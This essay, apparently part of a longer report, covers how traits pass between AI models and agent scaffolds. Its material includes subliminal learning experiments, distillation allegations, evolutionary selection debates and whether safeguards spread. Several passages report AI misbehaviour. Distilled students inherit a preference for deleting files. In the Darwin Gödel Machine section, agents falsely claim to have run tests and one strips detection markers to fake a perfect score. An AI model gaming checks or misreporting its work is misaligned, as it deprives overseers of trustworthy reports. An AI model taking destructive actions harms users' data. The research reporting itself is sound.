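Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits more demanding than a love of owls. They trained one teacher to count letters and another to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, and steered a third towards cheating at chess. The students learned only from unrelated text or numbers.

| Trait | Untrained model | Student | Teacher | Share of the teacher's gain |
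|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters correctly | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 48% |
| Predicting the network (R²) | Almost no usable answers | 0.38 | 0.92 | 41%, counting from zero |
| Trying to cheat at chess | 10.9% | 58.3% | 100% | 53% |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the predictions explain, so 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The last column is calculated the same way as the surviving share of a copied scaffold part's effect. About half of each trait passed to the student, even though the data contained no visible trace of it. But the network task worked only when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. R² was 0 when it learned from the teacher's text alone, which is normally all a competitor can obtain from a closed model.

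Dang and colleagues studied a habit that matters more in agents, a preference for destructive actions. They trained a Llama teacher on 150 tasks where deleting something was the right answer, then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as generating reports. They discarded every plan that contained words like "delete" or "purge" and trained a student on the rest. In 100 ambiguous situations, such as dealing with a suspicious file, the student chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The student's rate ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% across three repetitions.

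Part of this increase came from the training plans being short and going straight to an action. A control student trained on similar plans without the deletion bias reached 6.9%. The researchers then let the agents investigate before acting and carried out their decisions in a simulated environment. The biased student destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, the control student in 11.2% and the original model in 6.4%.

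The filter itself may have carried some of the signal. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the student could have learned from which tasks were missing. Dang and colleagues couldn't determine how the student picked up the habit.

A habit passes on much more reliably when nobody tries to remove it. The control student's teacher had learned to choose reversible actions, such as archiving a file, and the filter left those actions in the teacher's plans. On tasks that required deletion, that student still chose the reversible action 82.7% of the time, compared with 1.0% for the original model. In ordinary distillation the developer wants the student to learn what the teacher does, so results like this one are a better guide than the filtered experiments to what usually passes.

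Scaffold text could still override the inherited habit. When the prompt forbade destructive actions, the student models took one in at most 3% of trials in nearly every case.

### From the prompt into the weights

In the owl experiment, the teacher's preference came from its system prompt, and the student had no such prompt. Training had moved behaviour from the scaffold into the weights. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, examined how this happens. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded them with and without the prompt about loving an animal, and averaged the difference:

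v = E[h(trait prompt + x) − h(neutral prompt + x)]

Here x is a request and h is the activations it produces. Adding v to the activations of an unprompted model had much the same effect as the prompt. Training on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's activations in nearly the same direction as v, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the student's preference.

Students did not inherit prompts whose effect a single shift could not reproduce. In Qwen, these included the prompts about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs. Many rules in commercial prompts apply only under certain conditions, so they may not be passed on either. Evidence on conditional behaviour is mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a request contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of such requests and never for requests with a man's name. Dang and colleagues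 found that students inherited nothing from a teacher that deleted files only after a trigger phrase.

A developer can train a prompt's effect into a model directly, without hiding it in lists of numbers. For example, the developer can run a model with an instruction to ask before deleting anything, save the conversations, remove the instruction from them and train the next model on what remains. If the training works, the new model asks without being told, and the developer can delete the instruction from the scaffold.

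Inheritance is hard to measure by comparing prompts, because developers who remove a rule from a scaffold may have abandoned the behaviour or trained it into the model. If they trained it in, the model's behaviour descends from the prompt, since a different instruction would have produced a different model. Some of what models pass on may therefore have begun in scaffolds.

Weights can also hold behaviour that a prompt can't reproduce. Dubiński and colleagues found no system prompt that made the original model as good as the student models at counting letters or predicting the network.

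Leaked prompts could also enter a competitor's training data. The collections on GitHub are public, so a developer who gathers text there could easily include them, though outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data to check. A model trained on a prompt as a document might learn to reproduce it without learning to follow it. Records of an agent at work would be more useful for teaching the behavior, because they show the agent following its instructions.

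### Distilling a competitor's model

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that leading developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. This is vertical inheritance. Distilling a competitor's model is horizontal transfer, and Anthropic prohibits it.

In the same post, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing so through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot allegedly concentrated on coding and tool use, the abilities an agent most needs. DeepSeek allegedly also had Claude grade answers to guide another model's training. Anthropic said that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

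In June 2026 Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). OpenAI had made similar claims about DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee (Liu, 2026, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*). On 30 September it accused Moonshot too (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

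These are allegations by competitors. Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, account details and information from partners, but its post doesn't include the underlying data. Anthropic also uses the allegations to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. Chen and Zhang (2026) quote Tian Feng, a former research director at the Chinese company SenseTime, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*. Tian calls distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to hold back Chinese competitors. His point about the method is fair, but it doesn't address whether the accounts existed.

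Even if every allegation is accurate, the numbers are counts of requests, not measures of inherited behaviour. Measuring inheritance would require training the same model with and without Claude's answers and comparing the results. Dang and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of what can pass between model families. A Qwen student of the Llama teacher chose destructive actions first in 25.5% of trials, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen, though in one of three repetitions the student did so less often than the original.

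If Anthropic is right about Alibaba, Qwen Code could have picked up behaviour from Claude in two ways. Its scaffold contained instructions that matched Claude Code's, and its Qwen models may have learned from Claude's answers. It would then be hard to tell which of the two produced a similarity between the agents without testing Qwen's model in another scaffold.

### Whether a new model has a parent

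Developers start many new models from random weights instead of an older model's weights. Such a model might seem to have no parent and inherit nothing, which is the main reason to doubt that models form lineages.

But a parent can pass on form without passing on material, as Godfrey-Smith accepts for retroviruses. If an older model wrote or graded the examples used to train a new one, different answers or grades would have produced a different model. The new model then inherits some features from the older one, even though it copies none of the older model's weights.

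This reply doesn't work if the two models share only human-written data and training code. An error in the data may then appear in both, but changing the older model would not have changed the newer one. The models are more like siblings, and the developer copied the dataset. Training data may therefore be a heritable unit separate from both the model and the scaffold. Ordinary web text raises the opposite problem, because thousands of models and people may each have contributed a little, and no single one is a meaningful parent.

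### Models and scaffolds as carriers

| | Copied or fine-tuned weights | Distillation | Scaffold parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Exact for a copy, often high after fine-tuning | Partial and variable | Exact for text, but the effect depends on the model |
| Cost of copying | Low if the weights are public | From hours of computing to millions of requests | Almost nothing for text, more for code |
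| Number of copies | Unlimited if the weights are public | One new model per training run | Unlimited |
| Lifetime | Years for public weights, the owner's choice for hosted models | The student's lifetime | Often months for wording, longer for some names and formats |
| Recombination | Difficult | Possible by choosing teachers and requests | Easy |

Small-scale distillation can take little computing time. Dang and colleagues ran all their experiments in about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Distilling a model to compete with Claude would take vastly more, while copying a paragraph from a leaked prompt takes seconds.

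A hosted model can be used only while its owner offers it. By September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues could no longer use the OpenAI service that Cloud and colleagues had used to fine-tune GPT-4.1. They could still use a version of Ministral from October 2024, because anyone can keep a copy of public weights. A withdrawn model's behaviour can still continue in models that learned from it.

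The clearest advantage of scaffolds is that they are easy to recombine. A developer can take one rule from Claude Code and another from Codex and put both in the same prompt. It is harder to cut a single habit out of a weights file. Developers can add or remove a LoRA correction separately, but it fits only the model they trained it for. Distillation is more flexible, since a developer can collect coding examples from one teacher and writing examples from another. However, the student may also pick up traits that nobody selected.

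Premise 5 is therefore doubtful as a general claim. In Liu and Han's experiment, the choice of model explained nearly all the differences in how many hard programming tasks agents solved, and developers can pass such abilities on through fine-tuning and distillation. Models are therefore probably the more important carrier of abilities. The case for scaffolds is stronger for specific conventions, such as the line crediting Claude as co-author, which a competitor can adopt in a minute and keep when it changes models. Both weights and prompts can transmit dispositions such as caution about deleting files, and no experiment described here measures how much of the difference between real products came through each.

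## Why some parts spread, and which faults and safeguards they carry

Premise 6 is that scaffold parts spread because of their effects. But a part can also become common because it comes from a famous product, because it is bundled with something developers want, or by luck.

Bundling can win a product many users, as web browsers show. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recalls that some websites required Microsoft's Internet Explorer and that Microsoft prevented users from removing it. As the web changed, the browser failed on more and more sites, and people stopped using it anyway. Microsoft's newer browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome. Quality eventually mattered, but early user counts would have been a poor measure of it.

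Scaffold parts come in bundles too. For example, the scaffold that Lin, Liu and colleagues evolved combined useful memory with a system prompt that didn't help on its own. Anyone who copies the whole scaffold for its memory also copies the prompt.

Even a careful count of copied parts can be misleading if some products are more popular than others. Suppose a famous product has 40 useful parts and 10 useless ones, while an obscure product has 10 useful parts and 40 useless ones. Developers copy half of the famous product's parts and a tenth of the obscure product's, without regard to usefulness. They end up with 21 of the 50 useful parts (20 + 1) and 9 of the 50 useless ones (5 + 4). Useful parts seem to spread more than twice as well, but only because most of them were in the famous product. Comparing parts within each product would avoid this error, but nobody appears to have published such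 a comparison for real scaffolds.

A part can also spread because of an effect that has little to do with how the agent behaves. Pi's developers copied the opening of Claude Code's prompt to gain access to Anthropic's server. The text spread because of what it does, so it satisfies premise 6, but it is not evidence that scaffolds transmit behaviour. Similarly, the main advantage of the hook names Codex copied is probably that many users already know them, which would help just as much if the names were badly chosen.

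### Natural selection or domestication

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applies Lewontin's conditions for natural selection to AI as a whole. He expects AI agents to vary because different groups will want them for different purposes. He also expects later agents to resemble earlier ones whenever developers copy, learn from or are influenced by the earlier ones, and he considers this sufficient for inheritance even if the agents don't reproduce. Finally, he expects some agents to spread more than others, partly because companies with less capable designs will copy more capable ones.

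He then argues that competition will favour "selfish" agents, whose behaviour, intentionally or not, spreads their own information at the expense of others. In his example, some companies replace the constraint "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the looser constraint has more options, so it generally outperforms one with the stricter constraint.

A constraint of that kind could today be a line in a system prompt. The argument therefore implies that developers who borrow a competitor's instructions would tend to keep the lines that get work done and drop or soften those that get in the way. Hendrycks also observes that merely appearing useful can help a product spread. By the same reasoning, an instruction to report success confidently could become common even if it made the reports less accurate.

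In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich (2024) reply directly to Hendrycks. They agree that AI development can satisfy Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs. Their test for domestication is who controls reproduction. Humans decide which AI systems to develop, approve and release, so by this test AI systems are domesticated, and developers can weed out the ones that behave badly. Domestication doesn't make them safe. People have also bred dogs for aggression, and an army could select the most lethal AI systems while keeping full control of their reproduction.

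Boudry and Friederich add that natural selection weakens as developers share improvements across lineages, because sharing mixes the lines of descent. This objection is good if the unit of selection is a whole product line, but weaker if the unit is a part. Antibiotics select strongly for resistance genes even though those genes move between species. In the earlier Price equation example, a transfer counted as selection when the unit was a passage of text.

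Much of the copying described so far looks like domestication. A developer reads a competitor's code, sees that it solves a problem and adapts it, as the developers of Hermes did. But domestication comes in degrees. Darwin described an intermediate category, unconscious selection, in which people change a breed by favouring certain animals without planning the result. Boudry and Friederich likewise distinguish ideas that people copy mindlessly from ideas that they deliberately direct. Someone who pastes in a whole leaked prompt because the product works well is closer to Darwin's unconscious breeder, since they chose the product rather than the individual lines.

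Deliberate choices can also add up to a trend that nobody intended. If every company finds that users dislike confirming commands and deliberately removes a few confirmations, agents across the market could end up rarely asking before they act. Boudry and Friederich accept that competition can have unintended outcomes like this, but deny that it amounts to blind selection.

The debate resumed in 2026 with a paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry. Its abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in open environments. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* classes the repeated testing and revision of system prompts as a breeder scenario, because humans define the benchmarks and control what gets copied.

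In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, and such tests can miss rare catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry grants that this is probably true and carries some risk, but adds that dog breeders worked for millennia without understanding genetics. That comparison is less reassuring for prompts, because a breeder lives with the animals for years, whereas a developer may test a copied prompt for an afternoon.

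Boudry also quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who wrote that selection in machine learning acts on "parameters, architectures, and training procedures", not on whole systems that have to survive. That list could also include scaffold parts. Selection on a part doesn't give the part, or the agent that contains it, any interest in its own survival, so evidence for premise 6 would not by itself support Hendrycks's conclusion about selfish agents.

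According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the 2026 paper calls for the "reproduction" of AI systems to remain under complete, centralised human control. Humans control nearly all the copying of scaffold parts described here, but no central authority does. Anthropic, for example, could not retrieve every copy of its code after the Claude Code leak.

### The reasons developers give

If developers choose parts for their effects, their records should show it. Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the instruction stacks of Codex, Gemini CLI, OpenCode and Qwen Code to the developers' notes and discussions. They left out Claude Code because its repository is private. A language model did most of the tracing and classification. Human reviewers checked a sample, in which 795 of 798 links between a change and its source were correct.

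The changes came from 496 groups of edits, each usually a single pull request (a proposed change that other developers can review). The developers gave a reason for 444 of them. They cited the model's behaviour for 150 groups, a new capability for 127, maintenance for 102, and safety or security for 13. A group could have more than one reason.

Nearly all the developers who cited model behaviour (146 of 150) explained why they had changed the instructions. In 114 of the 127 cases where developers cited a new capability, they explained only the accompanying code, such as a new feature. Much instruction text therefore enters a product bundled with something else, and this bundling happens within a single company.

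The figure of 13 probably understates how much developers care about safety. Paixão and colleagues give a Gemini CLI pull request titled "Fix issue where Gemini CLI can make changes when simply asked a question" as an example of a change to model behaviour. But an agent that edits files without permission is both a nuisance and a hazard. Similarly, developers explained 24 changes to text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations, citing model behaviour for 13 and safety for only two. These developers may have been improving a safeguard while thinking of it as fixing an annoyance.

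All of these are reasons for editing a product, not for copying from a competitor. A team that took a passage on to-do lists from Claude Code could truthfully record that it wanted the model to keep better track of its work. Developers may also leave their real motives out of the notes.

Still, the study gives premise 6 some support, because it shows developers revising text according to what they think it does. They can be wrong about this. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' test of 35 releases, Qwen Code's developers kept changing its scaffold without making it measurably better at fixing bugs. If such judgments also guide copying, parts spread because of the effects developers expect, which may differ from the parts' actual effects.

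### Breeding scaffolds in the laboratory

Selection among scaffolds is much easier to observe in an experiment, where researchers can record every copy and test. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran such an experiment with coding agents that edit their own scaffolds while the underlying model stays the same. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is beneficial. Zhang and colleagues replaced the proof with tests.

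The process starts with an archive of one simple agent. In each round, the system picks a parent from the archive, examines records of the parent's failed tasks and proposes an improvement. The parent then makes the change in a copy of its own code. The new agent attempts a few programming problems, and more if it does well. It joins the archive as long as it can still edit code, even if it scored below its parent.

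Better agents are more likely to become parents, but agents that already have many offspring are less likely to. If aᵢ is the share of problems that agent i solved and nᵢ is its number of working offspring, its weight in the draw is

wᵢ = 1/(1 + e^(−10(aᵢ − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + nᵢ)

An agent's chance of being chosen is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. An agent that solved 50% of the problems and has nine offspring gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. An agent that solved 20% but has no offspring gets about 0.047, so its chance is almost the same. This keeps weak designs available in case they lead to something better. The line that produced the best agent included agents that scored below their parents.

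Over 80 rounds, the best score on problems from SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included tools for viewing and editing parts of a file, a record of earlier attempts, and a step that generated several solutions and chose among them. These gains are too large to be explained by picking the best of many noisy scores, which always inflates the result somewhat.

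The experiment clearly meets Lewontin's conditions. The scaffolds vary, offspring resemble their parents, and agents that solve more problems tend to leave more offspring. Because the model never changes, selection must be acting on the scaffolds. The researchers chose the benchmark and wrote the formula, so this is also a plain case of domestication. No similar benchmark or formula determines which prompts competitors copy.

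Zhang and colleagues also reported that the system gamed one of its own measures. Some agents claimed to have run tools, such as tests, when they hadn't. The researchers had the system try to reduce these false claims, which a program detected from markers in the agents' output. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, against its instructions. This kind of search favours whatever raises the measured score, so it does nothing to preserve a safeguard that doesn't affect the score.

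Several systems from 2026 changed how scaffolds pass on improvements. Lin, Liu and colleagues' procedure revised one scaffold repeatedly instead of keeping a population. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) let a group of parent agents share experience, so a new agent could benefit from several lines at once. The method scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 56.7% for the best earlier self-evolving method cited in the paper. This sharing is a laboratory form of horizontal transfer, and the result suggests that mixing lines can speed up improvement.

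Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point to Continual Harness, an agent that refines its own prompt, skills, memory and subagents during one continuous run. It can also combine these refinements with updates to its model. They present this as a reason to check whether an AI system contains a working evolutionary loop. But one agent improving itself is closer to learning than to selection, because no rival versions are leaving different numbers of copies. It would become selection if operators copied the more successful agents.

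A scaffold that wins such a search may also fail outside it, as Wang, Ge and colleagues found when they moved evolved scaffolds to larger models. The search had selected those scaffolds only for their effects on one model and one set of tasks.

### Faults that travel with useful code

A developer who copies working code has little reason to look for faults in it. *ShadowMQ*, a 2025 report by Oligo Security, traces one fault through several inference servers, the programs that run a model and answer requests to it. These servers are a layer below the scaffold, but their developers copy code from each other in much the same way.

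Oligo's researchers found nearly the same unsafe method of receiving data in software from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Modular, and in the open-source projects vLLM and SGLang. The clearest evidence of copying is a comment in SGLang's affected file that marks it as adapted from vLLM. Modular's developers borrowed from both projects.

Meta fixed its own software in 2024, a year before the report, but the fix didn't reach the others because a copied file, unlike a shared library, doesn't receive later corrections. Copying can therefore keep a fault in circulation after the original developers have removed it.

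AI coding tools also share weaknesses. In *IDEsaster* (2025), the main report on them, the security researcher Ari Marzouk describes more than 30 vulnerabilities and reports that every product he tested was affected. Many of these tools add an agent to an existing code editor. Some editor features that were safe enough when only a person used them became risky once an agent could use them too.

This fault comes from the combination of editor and agent, so a review of either one alone could miss it. Its presence in several products does not show that the companies copied from each other. Cursor and Windsurf are both built on Microsoft's editor VS Code and would have inherited its features. Other affected tools use separately written editors with similar features, which is more like convergence. A shared weakness is therefore no better proof of copying than a shared ability, unless the code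 or a comment also matches.

Prompts can carry less obvious faults, such as web addresses, dates and version numbers that go out of date. Patsakis and colleagues searched leaked prompts for such details and found 922 in one Anthropic prompt of 34,900 words. Most were repetitions, but the prompt still named 15 different models. A competitor who copied it would have to find and update every such detail, and would get no notice when Anthropic changed the original.

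Instructions can also remain in use after they are no longer needed. Paixão and colleagues point out that a maintainer who finds no recorded reason for an instruction may be unable to tell whether it is a lasting requirement or a workaround for an older model. A competitor who copies the instruction usually knows even less about it, and may be running a different model.

### Whether safeguards spread as well

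Leaked prompts contain few forceful rules about harmful content for others to copy. Patsakis and colleagues collected 4,725 lines with emphatic words such as "NEVER" or "CRITICAL". Of these, 639 concern the correct use of tools and 56 concern harmful content, a ratio of 11.4 to 1. They call their figures rough because they used simple word patterns to get them and most of the files are leaks.

The ratio understates the safeguards in prompts. Another 478 emphatic lines are about editing files and keeping code safe, and these may be the more important safeguards for a coding agent. A single sentence can also matter more than a hundred others. Developers may say little about harmful content because they expect the model to refuse dangerous requests without being told.

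That last possibility would make copying risky. If a product relies on its model for refusals, a competitor who copies the scaffold and runs it on a less cautious model would not get that safeguard, and could not tell from the copied text that it was missing.

Permission code is easier to lose because it isn't part of the prompt that a competitor copies. The copied prompt might even mislead the new model by stating that the user must approve dangerous commands, when the new product has no such check. Forks avoid this problem at first because they copy the code too.

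The gap may be growing. According to Paixão and colleagues' summary, Barbaste and colleagues observed rules for behaviour moving from prompt text into structured configuration. Enforcing a rule through configuration is usually more reliable than asking the model to follow it, but a leaked prompt then contains less of what keeps the product safe.

Developers will notice a missing tool much sooner than a missing safeguard. Suppose a permission check prevents a serious loss in one task out of 10,000. If a developer copies the scaffold without the check and tests it on 500 tasks, the probability of seeing even one loss is

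1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

It would take about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing one such failure. Meanwhile, the product would seem slightly better without the check because it would interrupt the user less often. Müller and colleagues' concern about rare failures therefore also applies to a check that someone left out when copying. This is also a reason to expect Hendrycks's prediction to hold for some safeguards, even if no developer wants a less safe product.

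The limited evidence does not show safeguards disappearing. Text about permissions and hard-to-reverse operations did not shrink between the earliest and latest recorded releases of any of the five agents that Paixão and colleagues studied. In Qwen Code it grew by 3,400 characters and now makes up 12% of the instruction text. However, length is a poor measure of strictness, because adding exceptions also makes the text longer.

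Some safeguards have clearly spread. Anthropic's and Perplexity's browser assistants share much of their text on resisting hidden instructions. Most of the agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied now have hooks, which can block a tool call. Hooks are also useful for ordinary work, which may have helped them spread, but they protect only the users who set them up.

Other good defences have spread much less. Patsakis and colleagues looked for five defences against attacks on the prompt and found at least one in the prompts of 35 of the 62 vendors. Most of the 35 only told the model not to reveal its instructions, which evidently had not kept the prompts out of the collections. The five defences also include ranking the sources of instructions and ignoring commands embedded in other text, but only seven vendors combined three or more. Anyone could have copied examples of the stronger defences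 from the same public collections.

Some vendors may not need these defences because their products never read web pages or email, and others may have put them in code. But the pattern is consistent with developers mainly copying parts whose benefits they can see. If so, safeguards that users notice, or that come with a useful feature, should spread more easily than those that only prevent rare accidents. Nobody has yet tested this by comparing how often developers copy each kind.

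### Records of a part's origin

Rana and Singh propose that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records covering system prompts, stored memories, tool libraries, deployment settings and several kinds of changes to models. They also want agent variants to be digitally signed and revocable. Their main concern is AI systems that could copy and modify themselves, but the same records would help trace parts that people copy.

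A signature can establish where an agent came from only while the signature stays attached, and it would be lost if a developer pasted one paragraph into another prompt. The recipient's developers would have to record the origin of copied parts themselves when they copy them, and that record would need at least the following.

| What to record | What the record would help to establish |
|---|---|
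| The source product, its release and the exact text or code | Whether a likeness comes from copying, and which products need a correction |
| Every change made to the part | Whether a safeguard was lost on the way |
| The other code it relied on, including permission checks | Whether the recipient has everything the part needs |
| The reason for taking it | Whether the original problem exists in the recipient |
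| Test results with and without it, for each model | Whether it keeps its effect |
| Similar parts that the developers considered and rejected | Whether effects influenced the choice |

The last row matters most for premise 6. A record of only successful copies can't show that useful parts spread better than useless ones, just as a list of lottery winners can't show that a way of choosing numbers works.

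Some developers already record part of this. In their comments, Hermes's developers name the products they borrowed from, and the comment in SGLang's file helped Oligo trace the unsafe code. But the reasons for changes are often missing. Paixão and colleagues examined 496 groups of edits, and only 236 explained why the instructions themselves were changed. The researchers suggest linking each revision to the behaviour it should produce, the models it applies to and the tests that would reveal a failure.

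Paixão and colleagues recommend that evaluators outside a company report the agent's exact release, the model's settings and any enabled capabilities, and save the instruction stack where possible. Comparing prompts can't show whether a check exists to enforce them, so to trace safeguards, evaluators would also need to record the permission settings and test the checks directly, for example by having the agent attempt a forbidden operation on a disposable file.

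Companies that borrow from competitors have a reason not to record their sources. OpenEvidence's lawsuit against Pathway showed that a dispute over a system prompt can reach court, where a note naming the source of a copied passage would be useful evidence against the company that copied it. Open-source projects with compatible licences risk less by naming their sources, so the best-documented cases of borrowing may not be typical.
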